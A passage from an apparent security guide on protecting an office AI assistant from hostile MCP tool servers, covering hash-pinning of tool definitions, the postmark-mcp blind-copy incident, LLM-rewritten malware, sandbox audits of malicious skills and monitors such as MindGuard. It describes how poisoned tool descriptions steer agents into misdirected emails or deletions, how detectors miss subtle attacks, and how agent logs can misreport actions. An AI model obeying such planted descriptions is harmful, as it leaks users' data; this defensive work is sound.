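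These features save traffic and keep the model's information current when the server is honest, but they don't protect against a dishonest server, because the server controls all three. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the time limit as a hint and allows the server to change its tools before the limit expires. The calculator server can also change `add` without sending a notice and wait for the client's next request. The protocol's maintainers likewise told Shaikh and Montaruli that the attacker controls the notice.

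A notice can even speed up an attack, because the client fetches the new description sooner. A company should therefore check the list when a notice arrives, but should also check it without waiting for one.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and refusing or flagging any definition that no longer matches it. For the office assistant, a gateway between the host and its servers could pin definitions as follows.

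1. Receive the tool list that the host is about to use.
2. Write each definition in a standard form, so that differences in layout don't matter.
3. Compute a hash of the result.
4. When the reviewer approves the tool, store the hash and the full text with the provider, the server's address, the version, the reviewer's name and the date.
5. Each time a new list arrives, repeat the second and third steps and compare the hashes before the model receives anything.
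6. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, keep the new definition away from the model until somebody has reviewed it.

The gateway must look up each hash by both server and tool name. Otherwise, it might compare the calculator's copy of `send_email` with the company's. It must also check the same copy of the list that it passes to the host, because a malicious server could send the approved definition to a separate scanner and a different one to the host.

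The standard form can be simple. FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide for a popular toolkit for building servers, sorts the field names alphabetically, removes unnecessary spaces and applies SHA-256. In Python, this takes two lines:

```python
text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

Here is the calculator's approved definition, followed by the same definition with its fields in a different order:

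```json
{"name": "add", "description": "Add two numbers.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "properties":
   {"a": {"type": "number"}, "b": {"type": "number"}}}}

{"inputSchema": {"properties":
   {"b": {"type": "number"}, "a": {"type": "number"}}, "type": "object"},
 "description": "Add two numbers.", "name": "add"}
```

Both have the same standard form, and therefore the same hash:

```json
{"description":"Add two numbers.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"a":{"type":"number"},"b":{"type":"number"}},"type":"object"},"name":"add"}
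```

Now the provider adds one sentence to the description:

```json
{"description":"Add two numbers. Round the total to two decimals.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"a":{"type":"number"},"b":{"type":"number"}},"type":"object"},"name":"add"}
```

The text is different, so the hash is too. Someone needs to read the new sentence, because the hash can't show whether it is harmless, as it is here, or an attack.

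FastMCP's basic recipe would miss this change because it hashes only the tool's name, version and input schema. FastMCP leaves the choice of fields to each application and gives a second version that includes the description. If an operator copies the first version, description shadowing can pass the check every time.

The safest choice is to hash the whole definition, including the annotations and the settings inside the input schema. Annotations matter because a host may skip its approval prompt for a tool marked read-only. In the schema, according to a project description on Glama, a provider can add `x-mcp-header` to an argument without changing anything a reviewer normally sees. The client then copies the argument's value into an HTTP header, where every proxy along the route can read it.

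Some servers also supply general instructions for the model. These need their own hash because they are outside any tool definition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* lists them among the things that a manual refresh updates.

### One hash per tool

A company could instead compute one hash for a server's entire tool list. This would catch every change but also raise false alarms. The Model Context Protocol only recommends a fixed order, so a server may return the same tools in a new order. Long lists arrive in pages, and according to the protocol, a client may see duplicates or gaps if the tools change while it is fetching them. Two employees with different access rights may also correctly receive different lists.

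Separate hashes avoid most of these problems and show which tool changed. The gateway still has to compare the set of names, because a rug pull can work by adding a new tool. Some legitimate servers also add tools regularly. *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, from trackr.live, gives the example of a database server that offers new tools as new tables appear. The gateway can hold new tools for review while the approved ones keep working.

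### What to do about a mismatch

A gateway can respond to a changed definition in three ways.

| Response | Result for the office assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The calculator stops working until someone approves the change | An honest update causes an outage |
| Warn | The model receives the new description while the warning waits for a reader | An attack can succeed before anyone responds |
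| Keep the approved text | The model continues to see the old description | Calls can fail if the tool now needs different arguments |

A warning alone is a poor response to a changed description, even for a harmless tool like `add`, because description shadowing can affect an agent that never calls the tool.

Keeping the approved text is often the best compromise. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that when companies connect their own MCP servers, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools and their inputs until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. In the meantime, some changes to the server's tools, such as a new optional argument, may cause no trouble, but others make calls fail.

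ChatGPT does not notify administrators when an app needs review, and its error messages don't prompt users to update. Shay-NoodleSeed complains in *MCP App updates / notification* that an updated app "simply stops working" for users, so they assume it is broken. A company building its own gateway should alert the reviewer as soon as the gateway holds back a change.

The employee using the assistant is the wrong person to approve a change, because they want to finish their task and have probably never seen the original definition. In ChatGPT, workspace administrators and owners make this decision. Wes (2026), in *The dangerous part of the AI tool is who gets to edit*, suggests that the owner of the business process should reapprove a tool whenever it gains a new action, type of data, recipient or group of users, or its confirmation rules become weaker. If an employee only changes jobs, the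 ordinary access rules can handle it.

For the office assistant, the security reviewer could decide on wording changes, but the finance manager would also have to agree before an invoice tool starts sending data to a new company. A valid signature on the new definition would help the reviewer confirm who wrote it, but would not replace either decision.

### The cost of honest changes

Most mismatches will come from honest providers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 36.4% had changed their general description at least once. The study also scanned source code from 14,353 servers and found no planted instructions in tool descriptions, although the scanner could have missed disguised ones.

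Clients can't use the registry to detect changed tools, because none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. It does record the addresses of remote servers, and 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. But a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, which is a good reason to store the server's address with the hash and ask for approval again if the address changes.

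Ameur and colleagues measured how many new approvals pinning would require. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one in their sample. Pinning the name, description and schema would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, including 807 where only a description or title had changed.

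The number of approvals per update depended heavily on the type of server. The official reference servers accounted for 109 of the approvals, or about one for every three updates. Popular servers from other providers accounted for 1,895, or about eight per update. The researchers sampled at most 20 releases of each package and chose well-known servers, so these rates may not apply to a particular company's tools.

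Their own system, SchemaCaps, asks for new approval only when a new input schema may allow something the old one did not. In one real example, a command tool gained an argument that let the agent choose which shell would run the command. Every old call still worked, but a company's rules for commands in one shell might not cover another. SchemaCaps would ask for approval of this change, but not of one that only restricted the arguments. It reduced new approvals from 2,004 to 645.

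Much of that saving comes from ignoring descriptions, so SchemaCaps would accept the calculator's new directions for `send_email`. A company could use its method to sort schema changes by urgency but would still need to pin the descriptions.

Tool descriptions may change more often as providers automate the edits. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that reads records of agents' past work, looks for mistakes that clearer tools might have prevented, and edits the tools. On three of Netflix's production MCP servers, the system rewrote descriptions without changing any tool names, arguments or code. Agents then made 24% to 33% fewer tool calls on test tasks. On one server, they also completed 8 of 11 tasks instead of 6.

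Each of these edits would change the hash, even though the provider was trying to help. A provider could run AT-AT again whenever it had new records, perhaps every week, and the company could have another set of changes to review after each run. Some of the edits also resemble description shadowing. For example, one added an instruction for agents to prefer other search tools unless they knew exactly where to look.

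Delaying such updates for a few days may do little harm. The Netflix tests covered only 26 tasks across the three servers. On a larger customer-service benchmark, editing only the descriptions made no statistically significant difference to success in any of the three subject areas. AT-AT's clearest gain on that benchmark came from a version that could also change the tools' code.

### Showing only the differences

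A reviewer who has to reread a long definition after every small edit will soon start approving without reading. The gateway can reduce this problem by showing only what changed:

```diff
- Add two numbers.
+ Add two numbers. Round the total to two decimals.
```

Reviewing all 2,004 changes in full would take 334 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing only the differences would take about 33 hours at one minute each. These times are illustrative, but they show why the stored record needs the full approved text, since a reviewer can't see what changed from a hash alone.

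DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes storing a hash of each tool definition in a file alongside a project's code. When a definition changes, developers can review the difference like any other change to the project. ChatGPT also shows administrators what has changed in existing tools and leaves new tools switched off by default.

Grouping identical edits would save reviewers more time. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, one server for automating mobile phones added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. A reviewer could decide on all 37 changes together after checking that none of the tools had changed in any other way.

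Reviewers should read even short comparisons carefully, because an honest edit can remove a useful warning. In a test on a coding agent, AT-AT replaced an instruction to read an existing file before overwriting it with advice to use the edit tool for partial changes. The tool's code stayed the same, so any check in the code would still apply, but a reviewer should ask about an edit like this.

An attacker can also spread a harmful change over several updates, none of which looks alarming by itself. Shen and colleagues call this "gradual behavior drift". The reviewer should therefore occasionally compare the current text with the first approved version, and reread the whole definition if they differ substantially. The comparison should print invisible characters as codes, as the original review did.

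### How often to check

A company can compare hashes on a schedule or each time the host loads a tool list. In the table, changes are assumed to happen at random times.

| When the check runs | Longest time a change goes unseen | Average time | Chance of catching a change that lasts one hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Once a week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.6% |
| Once a day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 4.2% |
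| Every time a list loads | None | None | 100% if the host loads it |

The last column matters because an attacker can restore the approved text after an hour. A weekly scan would almost certainly miss the change, but a check at every load would stop the changed definition from reaching the model. To leave no gap, the gateway has to check mid-session refreshes as well as the first list.

Scheduled checks can also miss tools on servers that require a person to log in. In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report that their scan runs unattended at 04:00 each day and cannot list the tools on five of their remote servers for this reason. A gateway checks the list during the employee's own session, when the employee is already logged in.

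Checking at every load is also fast. The gateway that Ameur and colleagues built added about 1.1 milliseconds each time it listed tools. Its analysis of a changed schema could take several seconds, but a hash comparison does not need that analysis. A scheduled scan is still useful for servers that employees rarely open, because it gives the reviewer time to examine a change before somebody needs the tool.

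### Which products pin definitions

Support for pinning is patchy. The first seven rows of the table come from Ameur and colleagues' survey of 30 September 2026, and the rest come from the tools' own documentation.

| Product | What happens when an approved definition changes |
|---|---|
| Official TypeScript and Python kits | Use the new definition without asking |
| VS Code | Keeps the old approval, which is tied to the tool's name |
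| Claude Code | Refreshes the list; approval rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation does not say |
| Cursor | Documentation does not say |
| Vercel AI SDK | Uses the new definition unless the developer turns on a check |
| mcp-scan | Versions up to 0.4.5 pinned descriptions only; version 0.4.6 removed pinning |
| ChatGPT company workspaces | Keep the approved snapshot until an administrator publishes an update |
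| mcp-context-protector | Blocks the server's tools until the user approves the new configuration |
| toolprint | Records each definition's hash and shows changes for review |

The findings for Claude Code are based only on its documentation, so its actual behaviour could differ. The mcp-scan result suggests that older descriptions of the scanner may no longer be accurate, including the one by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, which says it checks tools against their approved versions.

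Vercel added its optional check in version 7.0.19. It covers each tool's description, input schema and title, but not its annotations. The developer has to store the hashes and decide how to respond to a change. An operator who sees "rug-pull detection" in a product's feature list should therefore ask which fields it covers and whether it is on by default.

A company whose client does not pin definitions can place a separate program in front of its servers. Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* works this way. It responds by blocking, which suits tools for which a short outage is acceptable. To test any of these products, the operator can use a harmless server and change one sentence in a description, then one argument, then one annotation.

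### What a matching hash can miss

Pinning detects changes from the first definition the company stored, so it misses a definition that was hostile from the start. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scan would record a poisoned tool as good if they had never seen a clean version. If the calculator's first description contained directions for `send_email`, the hash would match at every later check. The reviewer therefore has to read the definition before pinning it. For a server the company has used for months, the text saved at the original approval is a better starting point than what the server returns today.

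A matching hash, like a valid signature, cannot show that the tool's code is unchanged. Ameur and colleagues ran a staged test that included a case where the code changed but the hash still matched. The altered behaviour got past every rule they tried, including pinning.

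## Auditing code that changes between reviews

A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, so someone has to review the code as well as the definition. A review covers only the code as it was at the time, and how long the review stays useful depends on how the code can change.

| How the code can change | What a one-time review establishes | When the review expires |
|---|---|---|
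| The provider publishes a new package version | What the reviewed version contains | When the host installs a different version of the package or of anything it depends on |
| The code runs on the provider's own server | How the tool answered the reviewer's test calls | Possibly at the next call |
| The tool fetches or generates code while running | What the installed part does, and where it gets the rest | Each time the tool gets new code |
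| Someone, or the program itself, rewrites the code but keeps its effect | What that copy does | For the text, at the next rewrite; for the effect, when the effect changes |

### The email tool that began copying messages

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a package named `postmark-mcp` to npm. It let an agent send email through Postmark, and versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the next version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own address.

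Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, says its monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. Its researchers then found the added line. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, followed the next day. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Existing installations kept working and sending the blind copies.

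How many people this affected is unclear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't mean that anyone sent email with the package. Koi also says developers had come to rely on the tool every day, but according to the dates, the malicious version came only about two days after the first upload.

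Several common checks would have missed the change. According to Koi, the developer used his real name and had many legitimate projects, so verifying the publisher's identity would have been reassuring. Koi also says nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so hashes of the tool definitions would still have matched. An approval prompt would have shown only the recipients the model entered, because the code added the extra recipient afterwards.

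Asking Postmark would have revealed from the start that the npm package was not official, because the company says it had not published its MCP server there. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would also have exposed the problem, since there was only one new line to read.

### Code on somebody else's server

If the office assistant's calculator runs on the provider's machines, the reviewer never sees its code. The provider can change that code minutes after the review without changing anything on the company's side, and can make it behave differently for the reviewer's account than for an employee's.

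Regular test calls with known answers may reveal a careless change, especially if they come from an ordinary employee's account. Limiting what the company sends is more dependable. A calculator that receives only numbers, with no names or account details, can leak very little, whatever its code does. But a mail server needs the whole message, so the company must either trust the provider or run the software itself.

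### Code that arrives while the tool runs

A local tool can also run code that nobody reviewed. The best figures on this come from agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task. Skills run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, much like a local MCP server.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public catalogue. In 607 of them (86.3%), the user or agent first had to install a fake prerequisite. A reviewer who read only the skill's folder would have found a harmless-looking task and an installation step. The harmful code was outside the folder, and the attacker could replace it at any time. Most of these skills came from a few large campaigns, so the percentage mainly reflects what those attackers preferred.

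A program can also ask a language model to write its code while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. While posing as an image generator, it asked an openly available model for Windows commands to gather system information and copy documents, ran whatever the model returned, and sent the results to the attackers. A scanner looking for known harmful commands would not have found them in the file, but a person reading it could have found the requests to the model, which plainly asked for commands to copy the user's documents.

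### Code that changes its own text

Malware authors have long disguised programs by changing their form. *Metamorphism* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of virus that do this. A *polymorphic* virus keeps the same main body in encrypted form and changes the small part that decrypts it. In a *metamorphic* virus, the main body changes too.

PROMPTFLUX, described in Google's November 2025 report, is an early example of malware built to rewrite itself with a language model. It prompts Google's Gemini model for new versions of its source code meant to evade antivirus software, and one variant requests a complete rewrite every hour. However, its self-update function was switched off in the code Google describes, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

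Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) points the same way. It lists four malware families that use language models for disguise, including PROMPTFLUX, and calls such efforts "often experimental". Attackers padded two of the four with useless code written by a model, but those two do not rewrite themselves. One of them checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

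The closest case to MCP is SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through npm packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports at least 19 infected packages. The worm adds a malicious MCP server to the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. According to SC Media, it also contains a component for rewriting its code with a language model on the victim's machine, but the component was disabled in every sample researchers saw.

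Attackers have built self-rewriting code, but none of these reports describes a tool server rewriting itself in a live attack. Cost probably isn't the obstacle. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a program that steals data. When they showed the model its earlier versions and told it to avoid them, the results differed enough in structure that some machine-learning classifiers had trouble grouping them. Each working copy cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

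Seven small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, could not reliably produce such variants. This is mildly reassuring about malware that depends on a model running on the victim's computer, although many computers can run larger models.

### Why matching known text fails

A list of hashes of known malware catches only exact copies. A *signature*, which matches a characteristic fragment, can also catch altered copies that keep the fragment. In the experiment by Hortea and colleagues, the model always connected the parts of the program in the same way, and one signature for those connections detected every copy. An attacker could evade that signature by changing the connections.

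Pinning the approved files, as with tool definitions, blocks every rewritten copy, but it also blocks legitimate updates. It covers only files on disk, so it misses code that a program fetches or generates and runs directly in memory.

A reviewer can learn more from hashes by combining them with a record of the tool's behaviour. In the table below, the hash covers every installed file, including the tool's dependencies. The behaviour is what the reviewer recorded when running the same tests at both reviews.

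| | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Same hash** | No visible change. The approval stands. | Something outside the files has changed. Suspend the tool and find the cause. |
| **Different hash** | An ordinary update or a disguised copy. Read the differences; the earlier verdict on the behaviour still applies. | A new feature or an attack. Review it as a new tool. |

The calculator might start contacting an unfamiliar web address even though its files have the same hash as last month. The cause could be a setting, the date, or code it has downloaded. *ProbeID*'s three reinstalled tools might also be examples of this, unless some of their dependencies had changed.

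If the hash differs but the behaviour is the same, the provider may only have tidied up the code. The copies in the misuse experiment would also fit this description, since all of them steal data. The earlier verdict therefore matters, because a tool that behaves as before is probably still safe if it was judged safe then, but one that was stealing data still is.

`postmark-mcp` belongs in the last box only if the reviewer's tests sent an email and recorded every recipient. If the tests had checked only whether Dana's message arrived, version 1.0.16 would have looked like an ordinary update.

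### Keeping the approved code in place

A company can prevent many changes from reaching its machines unreviewed. For the calculator, the first step is to put the version number in the launch command:

```json
"calculator": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-calculator@2.1.0"]
}
```

Without `@2.1.0`, this command can fetch a newer version whenever the assistant starts. But the number doesn't fix the versions of the other packages the calculator uses. For that, the company needs *locked dependencies*, which are recorded in a file that lists the exact version and hash of every package. It can install the calculator once from that file and have the host launch the installed copy.

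Waiting before accepting new versions also helps. Koi's report came eight days after the release of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, so a one-week delay would have been slightly too short, but two weeks would have been enough. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the reviewer needs a way to approve urgent ones sooner.

If a project has a *reproducible build*, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A reviewer can therefore check whether the published calculator package came from its public source by building that source and comparing hashes. If the hashes differ, the package contains something else or the build is not really reproducible. A match shows only that the package came from that source, so somebody still has to read the source.

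The company should also forbid tools from fetching code while running. A written policy won't stop a dishonest provider, so a sandbox has to enforce the ban by blocking all outgoing connections except those on a short list. The calculator needs no outgoing connections, so the sandbox would block them all, and the calculator could not download a second program or use an outside language model to write one. Making its installation folder read-only would also keep it from replacing its own files.

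This protection is weaker for tools that need the network. A mail tool has to contact its mail service, and `postmark-mcp` stole messages using only that connection.

### Comparing two versions in a sandbox

When a new version arrives, the reviewer can compare what it does with what the approved version did.

1. Install each version in its own disposable environment, with no real data or passwords.
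2. Add decoy files and credentials, using different ones for each run.
3. Send both versions the same calls, including some unusual inputs.
4. Record the files, network addresses and credentials that each version uses, the programs it starts, and the full content of anything it sends.
5. Repeat the calls with a different date, user name and machine name, in case the code waits for particular conditions.
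6. Investigate every difference between the two records.

An update to a mail tool like the one in `postmark-mcp` would probably produce a record like this:

| | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | Its own folder | Its own folder |
| Network addresses | The mail service | The mail service |
| Credentials used | The mail service key | The mail service key |
| Recipients of the test message | Dana | Dana and an unknown address |

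The first three rows match because a blind copy travels through the same mail service as the original message. Comparing files, addresses and credentials catches many kinds of theft, but when a tool sends data, the reviewer also has to examine what it sends.

The record should come from the operating system rather than the agent. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the agent's log contains one successful tool call, but the system's records for the same call show a program opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside address. *AgentSpy* also lets an attack run to completion in an isolated environment, because blocking the first harmful step would prevent the reviewer from seeing the later ones.

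The agent's account can also be wrong in the other direction. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which tests skills in a sandbox, an agent's statement that it refused or skipped a command does not count as evidence that the behaviour took place. The paper also warns that one run without a malicious action is not enough to call a skill benign.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) deals with that problem by allowing three verdicts. A suspicion is confirmed if the suspect code runs and the records show the harm. It is refuted only if that code runs under complete monitoring and the harm does not occur. In every other case, such as a timeout or a refusal by the agent, the result is inconclusive. The decoy secrets are unique to each run, so if one turns up on an outside server, the reviewer knows which skill took it and when. A company could apply both ideas to MCP servers.

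### A sandbox test of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this kind in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two community catalogues and looked for deliberately malicious ones. One of the skills they caught was a calculator, `math-calculator`, that secretly gave an outsider control of the user's machine. They left out MCP servers, so their counts are not estimates for MCP, but their method would suit local servers.

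They narrowed the collection in three stages:

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of all skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in the code or instructions | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious in the sandbox | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

In the sandbox, the researchers ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. They planted fake keys and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. Two researchers then separately reviewed all 762 skills that triggered an alert, comparing each skill's documentation with its code and recorded behaviour. Most of the 605 they did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing software, that do sensitive things openly.

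The two reviewers also checked the confirmed skills for "shadow features", capabilities that nobody could infer from the public description. They counted a feature only if both agreed, and found at least one in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%). Of these features, 47.2% were undocumented network addresses and 18.4% were code that acts only under certain conditions. Only 15 skills disguised their code. Comparing a tool's stated purpose with its behaviour would therefore have exposed far more of these skills than searching for disguised code.

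One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, imitating different brands, so the percentages partly reflect that one campaign. Another skill copied a legitimate one almost exactly but added three lines that made it upload the user's files. As with the change to `postmark-mcp`, a reviewer could easily miss these lines when reading the whole skill but would quickly spot them by comparing it with the original.

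### How often the test was wrong

Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their method labelled malicious were malicious. They tested it on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills, split into five groups, and report an average of 0.6 false alarms per group. That average implies three false alarms in total, so at most 150 of 153 malicious labels would be correct, or 98%, which is lower than the reported 99.6%.

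Either figure is very good, but the test was easy because it mostly left out harder cases, such as security tools that resemble attacks. The malicious skills came from the 157 that the same method had already confirmed, and the benign ones came from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. The researchers also replaced 12 benign candidates on which the reviewers disagreed. As further support, they note that the catalogues eventually removed all 157 reported skills, although a catalogue may remove a skill simply to be cautious.

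The method's misses are much harder to estimate. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that had matched a pattern but were never confirmed:

| What the reviewers found | Share of the 413 |
|---|---:|
| Dormant code that did not activate within 60 seconds | 93.2% |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% |
| Attacks that need more than one session | 1.9% |

The paper's appendix calls the first group "dormant malware". If that were right, there would be about 3,850 such skills, and the sandbox would have caught only about 4% of the malicious skills among its candidates. About 95% of the skills flagged by the pattern search would also be malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that such searches cannot separate malicious code from ordinary code. Many of these skills may contain harmless conditions that look suspicious. The miss rate could be anywhere from modest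 to very high, and it doesn't include malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern.

The researchers are right to call 157 a minimum. Their results were also going out of date quickly, because the number of skills was 12.6 times as high in a later count in 2026.

A company testing a handful of servers can test each one for far longer than 60 seconds, but it can't try every date, machine name and sequence of calls. For the calculator, the simplest solution is to keep it in the sandbox after the audit, without access to the network or employees' files. Code that waits three months to activate would then be unable to read those files or send data out.

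## Watching calls and keeping logs that identify the provider

If the calculator server passes every review but turns out to be hostile, the company can still limit the damage, because the office assistant acts through tool calls and a gateway can inspect each one before forwarding it. If a harmful call gets through, a good log lets the company work out what happened.

### Three checks on a single call

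The *provider check* compares the server about to receive a call with the one the company has chosen for that job. Anbiaee and colleagues describe a tool by the metadata the client can see, such as its name, description and schema, and argue that it also needs a verified provider identity. The company could record that only `company-mail` may send email, and the gateway would then refuse to send a `send_email` call to the calculator server. The company still needs this check even if a cautious model asks the employee which tool to use.

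The *argument check* compares the values in the call with the user's request. If the employee asked the assistant to mail Dana, the recipient should be Dana's address. A program can check recipients, amounts and file paths this way, but the wording of a message is harder to check.

The *data-flow check* looks at where information came from and where it is going. Text from the company's files may go to the mail server but not to the calculator, which needs only numbers. The NSA similarly advises companies to group tools by the sensitivity of their data and to restrict forwarding of parameters whose source is ambiguous.

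| What happens | Provider check | Argument check | Data-flow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator's copy of `send_email` receives a message for Dana | Stops it | Misses it, because the address is correct | Stops it, because the calculator may not receive text |
| The description of `add` changes the recipient | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it if company data may not go to outside addresses |
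| `tidy_workspace` deletes files | Misses it | Misses it if the call names no files | Misses it, because no data leaves |
| New code in the mail server adds a blind copy | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Permissions based on effects would stop `tidy_workspace`. The blind copy is harder to stop because the server adds it after the call has passed the gateway, as `postmark-mcp` did. Only a filter that checks the recipients in the mail server's outgoing traffic would detect it.

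The employee could do the argument check by reading the approval prompt, but only if the prompt shows the arguments. If it shows only "Allow send_email?", a diverted message looks the same as a genuine one, and the employee will probably click "allow" because they have just asked for an email.

A prompt with the full arguments is much better, but it still doesn't show where the address came from. The agent framework Agno can require confirmation before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this "verifies the action, not its provenance". The employee may spot an unfamiliar address but is unlikely to notice a wrong digit in an account number.

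### MindGuard: tracing a call to a description

In *MindGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the text that caused a call by using attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it writes each new piece. They found that when a hostile description had shaped a call, the model usually gave that description abnormally high attention, even though it never called the tool it described.

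MindGuard examines each call before it runs.

1. It divides the model's context into the user's request, each tool's description and the results of earlier calls. It also separates the new call into the tool's name and its arguments.
2. It combines the attention weights from all the model's layers, with the most emphasis on the middle ones. It removes "attention sinks", which are pieces of text that attract high attention whatever they mean.
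3. For each source, it squares the remaining weights and adds them up. Squaring makes a few strong connections count for more than many weak ones.
4. For every tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

```text
                    influence of the uncalled tool's description
anomaly ratio = ---------------------------------------------------
                 influence of the user's request
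                   + influence of the called tool's description
```

5. If a ratio exceeds the chosen threshold, it blocks the call and names the uncalled tool as the source.

Suppose the assistant calls `send_email` with the wrong recipient. If the employee's request has an influence of 0.2 on the arguments, the mail tool's description 0.3 and the description of `add` 0.6, the ratio for `add` is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would block the call and identify `add` as the source. Scoring the tool name and the arguments separately also shows whether the description of `add` influenced the choice of tool or the values passed to it.

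This can catch attacks that other defences miss. CaMeL, an agent design that relies on a trusted planning model, can require that an email's recipient come from the user. But the planning model also reads tool descriptions. If a malicious description leads it to write the attacker's address into the plan, CaMeL labels the address as coming from the user and allows the email. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, MindGuard traces the address to the malicious description and blocks the call.

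### What 94% to 99% precision means

Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 94% to 99%. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and average precision summarises it over all possible alarm thresholds. The precision a company would get at any one threshold could be higher or lower.

It also comes from the easier of two tests, in which the harmless calls came from sessions with no hostile descriptions. In the harder test, the harmless calls came from sessions where a hostile description was present but the model had ignored it, and average precision ranged from about 82% to 98%. When MindGuard correctly detected an attack, it named the right tool 95% to 100% of the time.

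The results at a fixed threshold are more useful. With the model Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 87.4% of attacks and flagged 0.4% of calls from clean sessions. At those rates, a company that made 10,000 calls, 10 of them manipulated, would get about 9 genuine alarms and 40 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine, but the total would still be manageable to investigate.

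Subtle attacks are a bigger problem at this setting. In one of the paper's examples, a hostile description led the model to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination, and the anomaly ratio was 0.38. In another, the model permanently deleted an email that the user wanted to mark as read, and the ratio was 0.51. Both would go undetected at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.3 would catch them but would also flag 8.2% of clean calls, or about 16 a day for an assistant that sends 200 emails daily. Wang and colleagues say that such covert descriptions rarely worked in the first place.

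Most companies can't use MindGuard on their own, because it needs the model's attention weights and commercial providers don't normally share them. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for those providers, and for organisations that run open models themselves. They tested it only on fairly small open models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, where it added less than a second per call.

MindGuard also leaves out calls to the hostile tool itself, on the assumption that ordinary permission systems will stop them, so it doesn't replace the provider check. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to influence a call without attracting attention, but acknowledge they have no proof.

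### When outside information is legitimate

A strict rule that the recipient must come from the user would block ordinary work. For example, if the employee says "Dana" and the assistant looks up her address in the company directory, the address comes from a tool even though the employee chose the recipient.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested an influence-based detection score modelled on a system called CausalArmor. They built 24 cases in which the user had authorised an action, then moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result. The action stayed the same, but the score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

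They also tested *AttriGuard* (2026), a causal attribution method that checks whether the model would still make a tool call with the influence of outside text weakened. It doesn't read attention. In the 24 cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in live runs where outside text contradicted the user, reducing unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%.

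Ahad and colleagues did not test MindGuard, so these error rates don't apply to it. But MindGuard's own clean test used only the first turn of each conversation, so it is weak evidence about calls that depend on earlier lookups. For the office assistant, a better rule would accept an address that the employee typed, or the directory's address for a person the employee named. The gateway can enforce this rule without access to the model.

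### Planted secrets that raise an alarm

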